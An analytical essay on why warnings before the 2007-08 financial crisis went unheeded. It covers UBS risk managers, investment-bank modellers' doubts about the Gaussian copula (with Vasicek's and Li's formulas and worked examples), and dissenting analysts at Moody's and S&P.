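The best evidence that UBS punished a warning comes from years earlier. In the spring of 2002, according to The Sunday Telegraph, risk managers from Zurich visited the New York traders who held about $25 billion of US mortgage positions. The risk managers reported that selling the positions would realistically take six months to a year, and they asked for a rigorous stress test. The bank eventually ran one that assumed American property prices would fall by 20% to 30%. It showed a loss of only $500 million, or 2% of the holdings, and the risk managers could not explain why the figure was so low. They still advised UBS to stop the business from growing. According to the newspaper, the bank's most senior risk officer replied by recommending that they look for work elsewhere.

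UBS answered that its losses came from securities based on 2006 and 2007 mortgages and had nothing to do with the positions of 2002. That is a fair point about the losses, but it does not address the bank's alleged treatment of its risk managers. The newspaper quotes the managers' report from the time but gives no source for the reply they received. If the account is right, a senior manager overruled their advice and tried to get rid of them. It is unknown whether the reassuring stress test counted against them.

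Five years later, the CDO desk was convinced it could sell about $50 billion of super seniors at short notice. Some of that confidence may have come from growth in the market since 2002. The people who would have questioned it may also have taken the advice and left, but neither investigation looked into that.

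## Investment banks: modellers who doubted the Gaussian copula and kept using it

Most of the risk controllers at UBS seem to have believed the figures they worked with. In the derivatives departments of other large investment banks, some of the people who had built the Gaussian copula told researchers before the crisis that they did not believe in it, but nearly all of them kept using it.

### From a correlation to a loss

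In *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the model to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who developed the first version between 1987 and 1991. He worked for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger pool, and he had to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together. There was almost no data on this, so he used the most familiar tool, the normal distribution.

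Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumed that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. On a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each company's assets have two parts:

X = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z

X is the value of the company's assets on this scale. Y is the state of the economy, which is the same for every company, and Z is the company's own luck. Y and Z are independent, and both follow the bell curve. The correlation ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each company's value depends on the economy. Y is the only influence the companies share, so modellers call this the one-factor Gaussian copula.

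Let p be the probability that any one loan defaults, and let N(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below z. N⁻¹ is the inverse of N. For example, N⁻¹(5%) is −1.645, because the variable falls below −1.645 on 5% of occasions. A company with a 5% default probability therefore defaults if X is below −1.645. In a very large pool of equal loans, the companies' own luck averages out, and the share of loans that default depends only on the economy:

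Share that defaults = N( [N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y] / √(1 − ρ) )

A 1-in-1,000 bad outcome means a Y of −3.09. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, the figure inside the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.316 × 3.09) / 0.949, or about −0.70, and N(−0.70) is 24%. Other correlations give very different results for the same loans:

| Correlation | Defaults in a middling outcome | In a 1-in-100 bad outcome | In a 1-in-1,000 bad outcome |
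|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 17% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 33% | 52% |

The average over all states of the economy is 5% in every row. A higher correlation makes ordinary times better and bad times much worse, so it helps investors in the lowest tranche of a CDO and hurts investors in the top one. A top tranche that starts to lose money when 30% of the loans default loses nothing in the 1-in-1,000 outcome at a correlation of 0.1, but it does lose money at 0.3.

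Vasicek's large-pool formula gives the probability that L, the share of loans that default, is no higher than some level x:

P(L ≤ x) = N( [√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)] / √ρ )

With p at 5%, ρ at 0.3 and x at 52%, the answer is 99.9%, which matches the last row of the table. Despite the model's name, these losses do not follow a bell curve. For loans with a default probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.4, Vasicek calculated that a lender who wants to survive 999 outcomes in 1,000 needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations of the loss, compared with 3.1 under a bell curve.

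Bank regulators adopted the same formula, with the same 1-in-1,000 case, to set how much capital banks must hold against loans. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) says that regulators did not mean to favour this model over others, and that banks should use whatever models suited their own risk management.

Vasicek's formula covers a single period, and it gives the number of defaults but not their dates. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, added the time until each company defaults. David Li had trained as an actuary and knew of work on couples, in which the death of one spouse raises the other's chance of dying. Actuaries modelled this with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one:

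P(A defaults by time s and B by time t) = C(F_A(s), F_B(t))

F_A(s) is the probability that company A defaults by time s, F_B(t) is the same probability for company B and time t, and C is the copula. In the Gaussian version, C(u, v) = N₂(N⁻¹(u), N⁻¹(v), γ), where N₂ is the normal distribution for two variables and γ (gamma) is their correlation. Li showed that CreditMetrics, a risk system J.P. Morgan released in 1997, already used this copula, though not under that name.

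One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five shaky companies defaults within two years. It is worth about 58 cents if the companies are independent and about 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. Li also took each company's default probability from current market prices instead of past default records, because he argued that a trading desk can only calculate its profit from current prices.

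### What the modellers thought of it

In a companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears ask why banks used a model that their own specialists disliked. The two articles draw on 114 interviews, 29 of them from before the summer of 2007. Eight of those early interviews were with modellers, five of whom gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of those opinions were negative.

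The critics knew the model well. One had built a rival to it and joked that the interviewer might run out of tape. Two had made important contributions to the Gaussian copula, and another a smaller one. A junior modeller at a hedge fund came closest to defending the model, liking its speed and flexibility, but was trying out a replacement and admitted that the Gaussian copula underestimated extreme events.

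Five people are a tiny sample, but they spoke before the large losses. Their opinions also fit MacKenzie's essay on the credit crisis, *End-of-the-World Trade*, which reports that even before the crisis no insider expressed complete confidence in the model.

All five modellers mentioned the same fault, known as the correlation skew. If the model were correct, a single correlation for the pool of loans would reproduce the price of every tranche, but users always had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. One interviewee explained that the model might give 0.03% a year as a fair return for bearing the risk of the top tranche, but no investor would read the prospectus, hire a lawyer and get the deal approved for so little. Investors wanted about 0.10%, simply because it sounded about right. To get 0.10% out of the model, users had to raise the correlation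 until the top tranche looked risky enough to justify that return.

The modellers' other, more private complaint was that nothing held the copula's prices in place the way trading holds option prices. In the standard model for options, a trader can in theory copy an option's payoff by trading the underlying shares. The option then has to cost the same as the copy, because otherwise traders would buy the cheaper one and sell the dearer. One of the copula's developers said of it in January 2007 that people used the same model with roughly the same inputs, "and therefore everyone kind of agrees on the same price". Another modeller refused to call the copula a model and preferred "an elaborate interpolation".

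There was plenty of dissent about the model, but it was not a warning about the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears recall that many of the interviews from 2006 and early 2007 felt uneasy, and that nobody could say exactly what was wrong.

### Why the doubters conformed

Until about 2005, the modellers had no good alternative to the Gaussian copula for CDOs. "So we were on base correlation and grumbling," one of them said, referring to J.P. Morgan's version of the copula, which had become the market standard. Better models then appeared, including one by the modeller Martin Baxter. The one bank that MacKenzie and Spears found had adopted Baxter's model was a fairly small participant in the CDO market. The other banks had practical reasons to keep using base correlation.

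One reason modellers kept using the Gaussian copula was that traders negotiated in its terms. Two CDO tranches are hard to compare by price, so traders ran the model backwards to find the correlation each price implied, and compared those figures. Quoting correlations also helped with deals that took more than a day. A hedge fund manager described agreeing on a correlation of 12% in the evening and letting the price adjust to overnight market moves. A trader with a different model could not negotiate this way.

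This reason explains only part of the conformity. Two banks could enter the same correlation into supposedly the same model and get returns of 0.99% and 1.01%, because they had programmed it differently. In 2004, J.P. Morgan tried to solve the problem by getting everyone to quote prices with Vasicek's simple large-pool formula. The attempt failed after its American rivals told the market that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model. By 2006, traders were giving up quoting prices for standard deals as correlations, but they kept using the Gaussian copula.

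Bonuses were a stronger reason. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal worth $95 million for $100 million. If the bank records the $5 million profit on the first day, all of it counts towards that year's bonus. If the bank spreads the profit over the life of the deal, the trader gets credit for $500,000 a year, and almost every trader would have left before the ten years were up. One interviewee said that in the early years of the market, traders often sold for 100 what their bank's own system valued at about 70, and that a single trade could bring in $20 million.

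To record a first-day profit, a bank needs a believable estimate of what the deal is worth. The energy company Enron had booked such profits freely before it went bankrupt in 2001, and afterwards regulators and auditors wanted banks to base their estimates on observable data. Nobody can observe the correlation between companies' defaults, so banks had often used the correlation between share prices instead, which auditors could easily dispute. In 2003 and 2004, the banks created standard tranches tied to fixed lists of companies, and these traded often enough to have public prices. A bank could then run the Gaussian copula backwards from those prices to get a correlation. Auditors accepted this correlation as an observation, partly because it came from the market-standard model, even though it existed only within that model, which its users considered wrong.

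In January 2007, a modeller who felt strongly that the Gaussian copula was flawed called it "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). The modeller said that without it, a bank's traders would all leave for competitors.

Risk controllers almost always used the Gaussian copula to judge hedges too. A hedge is a second position meant to gain when the first one loses, and its correct size depends on the model used to calculate it. A hedge sized with another model looked wrong to risk controllers, and they might not allow the trade. If a deal seemed badly hedged, auditors were also unwilling to treat the profit as certain enough to record on the first day.

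The data company Markit then compared each bank with the rest through a service called Totem. Every month it sent trading desks a set of imaginary CDOs to price and returned the other desks' prices without names. A desk whose prices were too far from the average got nothing back, because Markit suspected such desks of trying to move the average. Banks' accountants and risk controllers used the results to check their own traders, who could most easily pass by using the same model as everyone else with similar inputs. A modeller whose price differed because it was more accurate would have failed this check, as would one who had made a mistake.

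J.P. Morgan devised the version of the Gaussian copula that became the market standard, but did not use it for its own valuations until about a year later. One interviewee said the bank switched "because everyone else did".

### How a better model could lose money for years

In November 2007, a modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that someone who invented a far better model for CDOs and bet heavily on it would probably lose money. An example with hypothetical figures shows how this could happen.

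Suppose every other bank values protection against losses on a $100 million tranche at 1% a year, but the better model gives the correct value, 1.5%. The inventor's bank buys five years of protection at 1%. It has gained about $2.5 million by the better model, but nothing by the market price, which the auditors use.

The inventor also has to hedge. Suppose investors become more worried about companies in general. Under the better model, the protection should gain $600,000, so the inventor has set up a hedge that loses $600,000 then. But the other banks still use the Gaussian copula, under which the protection gains only $400,000. Its market price rises by only that much, so the inventor loses $200,000 overall. If investors had become less worried, the inventor would have made $200,000, but risk controllers take large swings in either direction as a sign of a bad hedge.

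Meanwhile, the protection costs $1 million a year. It pays off if enough companies default or if the other banks adopt the better model, and by then the inventor may have left the bank. The alternative is to hedge by the model that everyone else uses, which the modeller called "an irrational hedge". This is a thought experiment, and MacKenzie and Spears do not describe a bank that tried it and lost. But it explains why sensible people could agree in private that a model was wrong and still have no reason to be the first to drop it.

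Of the four fates of a warning, this case comes closest to the one where people voice the warning but nobody gives it any weight. There is no sign that managers told the modellers to keep quiet, and the trade press printed articles about the skew in 2005 and 2006. People could still think and say that the shared model was wrong, but the opinion was useless at work because a bank that acted on it could not record its profits or get its hedges approved.

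### The correlation crisis of May 2005

The modellers had already seen the model fail once. In the spring of 2005, many hedge funds and some banks held the same trade, which Whitehouse (2005) described in the Wall Street Journal article *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors*. A fund agreed to cover the first $10 million of losses on a pool of corporate debt in return for $3.5 million upfront and $500,000 a year. It used the model to calculate its hedge, $20 million of protection on a safer tranche, which cost $415,000 a year. The fund came out ahead as long as the outlook for all the companies in the pool changed together.

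On 5 May 2005, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut the debt of General Motors and Ford to junk, while the outlook for most other companies stayed about the same. Trouble at two companies threatens the lowest tranche of a pool but hardly affects the safer ones. Within two weeks, the price of covering the first $10 million of losses had risen from $3.5 million to about $6.5 million. The fund had a paper loss of about $3 million and made very little profit on its hedge.

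The shared trade made things worse. MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees believed that one large hedge fund had decided to exit, so it had to buy back the protection it had sold. This raised the price of that protection for every other fund with the same position, and they started buying too. Daníelsson and colleagues had feared the same kind of spiral from shared risk limits. To close the other half of the trade, the funds had to sell protection on the safer tranche. The price of that protection fell, so the hedge lost money as well. On some days, no correlation entered into the standard model reproduced market prices.

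The hedge fund GLG Credit Fund told its investors that it had lost about 14.5% in May. Its manager called the market's reaction too improbable for the fund's risk model to capture. The bad news concerned General Motors and Ford, but the sell-off affected other companies too. Acharya, Schaefer and Zhang (2015) later found in *Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk* that the cost of insuring companies in every other industry had begun to move much more closely with the cost of insuring those two.

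People disagreed about whether the funds had trusted the model too much. A banker told the Financial Times in May 2005 that people had thought the models "almost infallible". A modeller whom MacKenzie interviewed in January 2007 said that nobody was that stupid, and that traders knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. Whitehouse took a middle position, saying that the model let users change the assumption that all companies would move together, but that some investors, knowingly or not, had left it unchanged. The funds' losses don't show who was right, because a trader who knowingly accepted the risk would have lost just as much.

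After May 2005, the criticism reached the front page of The Wall Street Journal. In an article that September, Li said that the most dangerous part was "when people believe everything coming out of it" and worried that very few people understood the model, but he also said there was "not a better one yet." Darrell Duffie, a Stanford professor who advised banks, thought the market had adopted the model wholesale and taken it beyond its proper use. J.P. Morgan's head of market risk replied that the bank was "not stupid enough" to think the model omniscient and used many other measures.

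The market's quick recovery weakened the warning. Packer and Wooldridge (2005) reported in *Overview*, a review from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, that credit markets had just had their largest sell-off since 2002. But by early June, Bartholomew and Stein (2005) were reporting in *Top 250 2005* that confidence in new bond issues was back and stronger than ever. CFO reported that many people cited the two downgrades as proof that markets could withstand a big shock, although the BIS warned that the episode might not show how these markets would behave under real stress.

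Dealers told Haggerty (2005), a trade journalist, that the models were not to blame but would eventually change. MacKenzie and Spears found no major change in how banks modelled CDOs.

It is unclear whether studying the 2005 correlation crisis more carefully would have helped in 2007. The danger in 2005 was that a few companies would diverge from the rest, whereas in 2007 and 2008 it was that everything would fall together. As the American housing market weakened, Patel found in *Tranches of trepidation* that dealers were worried about a repeat of 2005, which was the wrong precedent for the super senior tranches that were about to fail.

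The model failed much more often in the larger crisis. The price of insuring the safest tranches rose so high that on many days no correlation could reproduce it. Banks had always assumed that creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default. They now assumed that recoveries would fall in bad times, which made the model work again on most days, and they kept using it. By then nobody could have kept it out of naive trust, which is the best support for MacKenzie and Spears's explanation that banks stayed with the shared model because it was hard to leave.

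### Whether the formula caused the crisis

Felix Salmon, the journalist who wrote about UBS's losses, gave Li's formula a much larger role. *Recipe for Disaster*, his Wired cover story (Salmon, 2009), called it instrumental in the losses that brought down the financial system. Salmon also reported that the mathematician Paul Wilmott had written in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities were notoriously unstable. He added that banks regularly asked Duffie to explain the copula, and that each time Duffie warned them not to use it for valuation or risk management. According to Salmon, banks ignored such warnings because they were making too much money and because the managers who could have stopped them did not understand the modellers' arguments.

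Duffie's remark in The Wall Street Journal supports part of this, since it dates from 2005. The claim about managers is also plausible, and would explain how a doubt common among modellers could fail to reach the people who decided what to buy. MacKenzie and Spears cannot confirm or refute the claim about managers, because they mostly interviewed specialists.

They do contradict Salmon on where the losses came from. The desks that used the full Gaussian copula dealt mainly in corporate debt and lost up to about a billion dollars each, which hurts a large bank but does not destroy it. Losses of $20 billion or more came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often built and which most banks hardly modelled at all. When MacKenzie asked a senior person at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. The firm had relied on the rating agencies, which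 mostly used simpler versions of the model that drew little on Li's work.

Not everyone who built mortgage CDOs was fooled by the formula. Two interviewees described using computer programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a AAA rating for most of the CDO. High yields usually go with high risk, so these people were taking advantage of risks the model missed. Scientific American's *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street* also rejects as too simple the story that clever people used mathematics to trick everyone else.

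Salmon's article is more reliable where it quotes Kai Gilkes, a credit analyst who had spent ten years at rating agencies. Gilkes thought the danger came from every trader adopting the model, rather than from any one trader doing so. His view agrees with what the modellers said about their own banks.

### Models as a way to question one's own view

People can also use a shared model to question their own beliefs. MacKenzie and Spears cite *From Dissonance to Resonance* (2012), a study by the sociologists Daniel Beunza and David Stark, who found that traders were thoughtful, independent and fully aware that their models could be wrong. They used models to work out from market prices what other people must believe, and compared those beliefs with their own. Beunza and Stark call this reflexive modelling.

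For example, a trader who thinks the correlation in a pool is 0.2 may find that the market price implies 0.35. The gap is a reason to stop and ask what other traders know. If the price also implies 0.2, the trader feels more confident and may take a larger position.

Checking a model against other traders' prices works well as long as those traders have formed their own opinions. In the CDO market, many of them had used the same model with similar inputs and had checked their prices against the same Totem average. A trader whose price matched the market's could easily mistake this for agreement among many independent people, when much of it came from using the same model. Beunza and Stark suggest that the success of such methods may sometimes lead to disaster, because the more traders rely on one another's prices to catch their mistakes, the fewer are left to notice a mistake they all share.

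## Moody's and Standard and Poor's: analysts who wanted the rating models changed

Most banks left the modelling of mortgage CDOs to two rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). According to MacKenzie, each agency rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs, so a mistake that both made reached nearly every buyer. Several people at the two agencies wanted changes before the ratings collapsed. They objected to different things, and hardly any of them had noticed the fault that ruined the CDOs.

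### How the agencies counted diversification twice

Each agency had one group that rated mortgage securities and another that rated CDOs. When banks started putting mortgage securities into CDOs, the agencies rated those CDOs in two stages. The mortgage group rated each security from its loans. The CDO group took those ratings as given and estimated how likely the securities were to default together. It already rated CDOs of corporate bonds this way, using ratings from the corporate department, so the arrangement was familiar and saved a lot of work.

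Giving credit for diversification suited corporate bonds better than mortgage securities. Much of the risk in a bond is particular to one company, such as a failed product, and an investor who holds a hundred bonds spreads that risk. Mortgage securities were already diversified across the country, so their main remaining risk was something that hurts all borrowers, such as a national fall in house prices. The mortgage group gave credit for diversification, and the CDO group then gave credit for it again.

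The agencies did better with CDO-squareds, which are CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. One group was responsible for both layers, so its analysts merged all the underlying companies into a single pool and ran the model on that. This made CDO-squareds less profitable to build, and the market stayed fairly small. The agencies earned fees from CDO-squareds as well, so MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labour, and not just the pursuit of fees, affected the ratings.

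### A correlation of 0.3

S&P released its Gaussian copula software, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. Its designers set the correlation at zero for companies in different industries and at 0.3 for companies in the same industry. Too few companies had defaulted to give them a firm estimate. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said the designers picked 0.3 partly because it produced much the same ratings as the simpler rules S&P had used before.

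S&P had even less evidence for estimating the correlation between mortgage securities. These securities had no share prices and had hardly ever defaulted, and until February 2007 there was no market from which to infer a correlation, as banks did for corporate debt. MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether S&P made a statistical estimate. One interviewee recalled that the data were too thin and that S&P used 0.3 again, partly for consistency. S&P had first chosen that number to keep its corporate ratings steady, and the profits of mortgage CDOs came to depend on it. Moody's got a similar figure from its own record of upgrades and downgrades.

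In 2001 the figure looked cautious. Subprime securities typically made up only 30% to 40% of the pool, and one study of losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 found an average correlation of 0.06. By 2004, subprime securities often made up three-quarters or more of the pool, but S&P had not changed the figure.

Critics of S&P's correlation assumptions objected to the zero correlation between industries. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, quote experts at Wachovia Securities who called that assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005. S&P updated its criteria that December. But MacKenzie found nobody who clearly objected at the time to the 0.3 correlation for mortgage securities, and no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in these CDOs and ignored it to earn fees.

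### Educated guesses at Moody's

Moody's had an older and simpler method. Gary Witt, a statistician who managed its ratings of mortgage CDOs from March 2004 to September 2005, later explained it to the FCIC. As Witt (2010), in *Statement of Gary Witt*, describes it, analysts replaced the real portfolio with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that default independently of one another. They called this number the diversity score, D. If every pair of bonds in a very large portfolio has a default correlation of ρ, the highest possible score is

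D = 1/ρ

Suppose a CDO holds $100 million of BBB bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and becoming worthless. Its top tranche is $70 million, so that tranche loses money only if more than $30 million of bonds default:

| Default correlation | Imaginary bonds | Defaults that reach the top tranche | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 of $5m | 7 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.10 | 10 of $10m | 4 | 1 in 970 |
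| 0.14 | 7 of $14.3m | 3 | 1 in 270 |

Witt would give the tranche in the top row Moody's highest rating, Aaa, and the one in the middle row a rating two steps lower. Moody's used a default correlation of about 0.14 between two subprime securities (default correlations are on a different scale from S&P's 0.3), but only about 0.03 between a subprime and a prime mortgage security. Mixing kinds of mortgages could therefore raise a CDO's score, even though they would all suffer if house prices fell. Witt understood these figures to be "educated guesses" from discussions with analysts.

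By 2004 Witt was worried that a method that assumed independent bonds no longer suited CDOs that held little except mortgages. Working at night and on weekends, he wrote a replacement that accounted for correlation. Moody's published it in August 2004 but did not adopt it for mortgage CDOs, and in June 2005 it switched to the Gaussian copula. Witt disliked the copula because the normal distribution makes extreme events very rare, but he accepted the decision as reasonable. He says he did not foresee the fall in house prices.

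Moody's therefore overruled him on the choice of formula, but his formula would probably have made little difference. In his own tests, his model and the copula produced very similar losses when he gave them equivalent correlations. With either model, someone would have had to enter a much higher correlation to get a substantially different result.

Witt explains that this was difficult because Moody's methods almost always relied on past data "as the only unassailable objective source of information", and neither the data nor market prices supported much higher correlations in 2005. The extra yield on Aaa mortgage CDOs had fallen from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005, which suggested that investors were becoming more confident. But many investors bought these securities because of the rating, so their confidence was a poor check on it.

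An analyst who expected a national fall in house prices had no recent American example to show a committee that required past data. This requirement is probably the most likely way modelling discouraged dissent at Moody's, although Witt doesn't name anyone who argued for higher correlations and lost.

### The model that S&P did not finish

By early 2004, the S&P analysts who rated mortgage pools did have a preliminary analysis suggesting that their model underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, which rank between subprime and prime. Frank Raiter ran their group from 1995 until he retired in 2005. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that the group built its 1996 model from the records of about 250,000 loans, and a version introduced in late 2002 or early 2003 from about 650,000. The preliminary analysis used about 2.8 million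 loans that the group had collected for the next version.

In its 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets, Raiter's group asked for money to develop the new model. Senior managers refused every time and gave no reason. The group's revenue had grown tenfold since 1995, and the group rated between 92% and 96% of the market. S&P adjusted the old model in March 2005, but as far as Raiter knows it never used a model built on the 2.8 million loans.

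Raiter has an interest in showing that his group was right, but an email from the time supports him. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' record of the hearing at which he testified, quotes an S&P employee who complained in March 2005 that the next version of the rating model could have come out months earlier. The employee blamed the need to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

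The email also shows the limits of what S&P knew. According to the email, subprime securities rated B and BB needed more protection against losses. Those grades are below the BBB tranches that CDOs bought, and far below AAA. BBB tranches of Alt-A securities also needed more protection.

Raiter believes that if S&P had adopted the new model by early 2005, deals made from the worst loans would have stopped being profitable. He may be right, but a better mortgage model might not have saved the CDOs. In July 2006 S&P changed its model to require 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities. In the earlier example of a $100 million pool, that would raise the cushion below the BBB tranche from $4 million to $5.6 million. If the pool lost 8%, the tranche would still lose $2.4 million of its $4 million. A CDO made from 25 such tranches would lose $60 million, of which $35 million would fall on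 its AAA-rated top layer.

S&P did not apply the 2006 model to securities it had already rated, and Moody's also kept its old ratings when it tightened its model. Raiter had seen the same reluctance earlier at S&P. He says upper management worried that re-rating old bonds would make ratings volatile and might reduce the agency's revenue. He argues that if S&P had re-rated them in 2005, downgrades would have warned investors early.

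The managers gave no reasons for refusing the money, so it is hard to tell whether they understood the warning and overruled it or gave it little thought. In either case, the dissenters had the better model, and the budget was the obstacle.

### A committee without a vote

When S&P rated a company's bonds, a committee of analysts discussed the company's finances, management and markets, and their vote carried a lot of weight. For a mortgage pool, the bank sent a file of a thousand loans or more, with at least 85 pieces of information about each, and the rating model calculated how much protection each tranche needed. A committee then met, but its members did not vote on the result. The chair only confirmed that the analysts had followed all the steps.

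S&P needed a model because nobody could have judged that many loans by reading them, but it did not need to give up the vote. An analyst who thought a lender had become careless had no obvious way to put that opinion into the rating. S&P also did not check the information about the loans, and Raiter says it discouraged his staff from even using the term "due diligence" because doing so might expose the agency to lawsuits.

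The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found an exchange at S&P from January 2007. An analyst rating a Goldman Sachs deal backed by loans from Fremont, a subprime lender, had noticed that Fremont's loans were performing badly and asked two senior colleagues whether they called for special attention. One replied that S&P did not treat them differently. The other asked whether the borrowers' credit scores were current and, on hearing that they were, approved the deal. Three weeks earlier, S&P analysts had passed around an article about Fremont cutting ties with 8,000 brokers because of bad loans. Moody's and S&P both gave five tranches of Fremont securities AAA ratings that spring, and all five later fell to junk.

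In this documented case, colleagues answered an analyst's concern with the standard procedure. The concern was mild, though, because the analyst asked a question and did not object to the rating.

Other S&P employees were much blunter. In June 2005 one wrote that changing the criteria to win deals was "putting the entire S&P franchise at risk". In December 2006 another called the CDO market a monster and hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The emails show that some employees felt free to share such opinions with colleagues in writing, but the subcommittee chose them from a very large number, so they aren't evidence of how common the opinions were.

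### The lawyer whom banks did not want

Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's, checked whether a CDO's contracts matched the model's assumptions. The main contract alone could run to 280 pages, and a small drafting error could change who got paid. Michalek told the Senate (*Statement of Richard Michalek*, 2010) that Brian Clarkson, who had taken charge of structured finance, visited the big investment banks to hear their complaints and then called in the lawyers one at a time. Clarkson told Michalek that he had a reputation for making too many comments and asked him why he should keep his job. Michalek's bonus shrank that year, and he cut his comments drastically.

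Several banks also asked Moody's to keep Michalek off their deals. Witt confirms that he received such a request from Goldman Sachs in late 2004 or early 2005. Goldman wanted a different lawyer for the next year, and Witt understood that if he refused, someone would call his superiors. He feared that Michalek would lose his job. The two men discussed the request and agreed to accept it. Witt's account deserves some weight because he admits giving in.

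Michalek compared his deals with those of a colleague whom banks liked for his quick reviews, and found that the colleague's deals had performed much worse. He admits this may have been luck, or that the most aggressive banks may have asked for the colleague.

Michalek's case is the clearest example in the evidence from the agencies of managers and customers teaching someone to keep quiet, and he thinks other lawyers learned from it. But his objections were about contracts, and his group accepted Moody's own mortgage ratings without question, including some that nobody had reviewed for more than two years. Silencing him therefore did not suppress a warning about house prices or correlation.

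Eric Kolchinsky, who had taken over Witt's old job, raised the alarm about the ratings themselves, but not until 2007. In September he told Witt that Moody's was about to downgrade large numbers of mortgage securities. He was afraid that his supervisor would make him keep rating new CDOs of those securities, only for Moody's to downgrade the CDOs immediately. Kolchinsky feared retaliation, so Witt wrote on his behalf to Andy Kimball, the head of credit policy. Kimball acted at once, and new CDO ratings had to take the coming downgrades into account.

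A few weeks later Moody's transferred Kolchinsky to another subsidiary. Witt found this disturbing but says he never learned the whole story. If the transfer was a punishment, Moody's penalised Kolchinsky for a warning it had acted on. The warning came far too late to affect the CDOs that banks already held.

### Moody's defence and the commercial mortgages

Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, and the head of its CDO group, Yuri Yoshizawa, defended the agency at the same hearing. McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010), in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, said that Moody's had published warnings about looser mortgage lending since 2003 and had steadily raised the protection it required. More than half of the mortgages behind an Aaa security from 2006 would have to default, and recover only half of the homes' appraised value, before the security lost any money. They said that Moody's, like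 most regulators and investors, had not foreseen how far and fast the housing market would fall.

This is a reasonable but incomplete defence of the mortgage ratings. MacKenzie reports that by July 2009 only 0.1% of the AAA subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. By early 2010, however, the agencies had downgraded more than 90% of those from 2006 and 2007 to junk, which means they now expected serious trouble. The defence is much weaker for CDOs made of BBB tranches, whose top layers could fail while the AAA mortgage securities survived. Moody's, like the analysts at UBS, had warned about the loans but still trusted the top tranches.

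McDaniel and Yoshizawa also said that committees decided ratings and that analysts could not discuss fees. In June 2007, however, a Moody's analyst told Merrill Lynch that he could not finish a rating until they had settled the fee. Merrill's banker accepted the fee on the understanding that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees.

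The handling of commercial mortgages, the loans on offices and shops, is better evidence in Moody's favor. Early in the crisis Tad Phillip, who worked on those ratings, told Clarkson and another senior manager that the commercial property market would get worse and that Moody's should raise its standards. They all expected to lose business, but they went ahead. Witt recalls that Moody's share of the market fell from 75% to 25% as issuers took their deals to more lenient agencies. Clarkson, who had threatened Michalek over customers' complaints, was willing to give up a lot of revenue for stricter ratings.

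Unlike earlier doubters, Phillip could point to markets that were already in trouble. Witt calls the case an exception that illustrates the rule about past data. Moody's may also have worried more about its reputation once the crisis had begun. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moody's managers always put market share first.

### Models, fees and workload

One way to compare these causes is to look at the size of the mistakes. MacKenzie compares the chance of default within three years that S&P assumed in its CDO model in June 2006 with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

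| Rating | Assumed chance of default | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| A | 0.088% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56% |

Rating standards also slipped. A study of mortgage securities that MacKenzie cites found that the share rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after adjusting for loan quality. In a typical subprime deal, that would shrink the layers protecting the AAA tranches from about 24% to 19% of the total. This decline matters, but it is small compared with S&P's error on BBB securities, which defaulted at more than a hundred times the rate it had assumed.

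Benmelech and Dlugosz tested one effect of fees more directly. An issuer who shops for the most generous agency may end up with a single rating, so securities with only one rating should do worse. They looked at 30,499 securities held by 534 mortgage CDOs. After allowing for type of security and year of issue, they found that those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than those with three. Securities that only S&P had rated did particularly badly.

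But only about 6% of the securities had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three. S&P and Moody's also gave the same rating to about 70% of the securities they both rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that ratings shopping may have played a part in the collapse, but it is not clear that it was the cause. They give more weight to the explanation that rating models underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a bad economy, although they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

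Their test can miss some of the pressure from fees. If an issuer threatens to drop one of two agencies, both may become more lenient. This would look the same in the data as two agencies making the same honest mistake.

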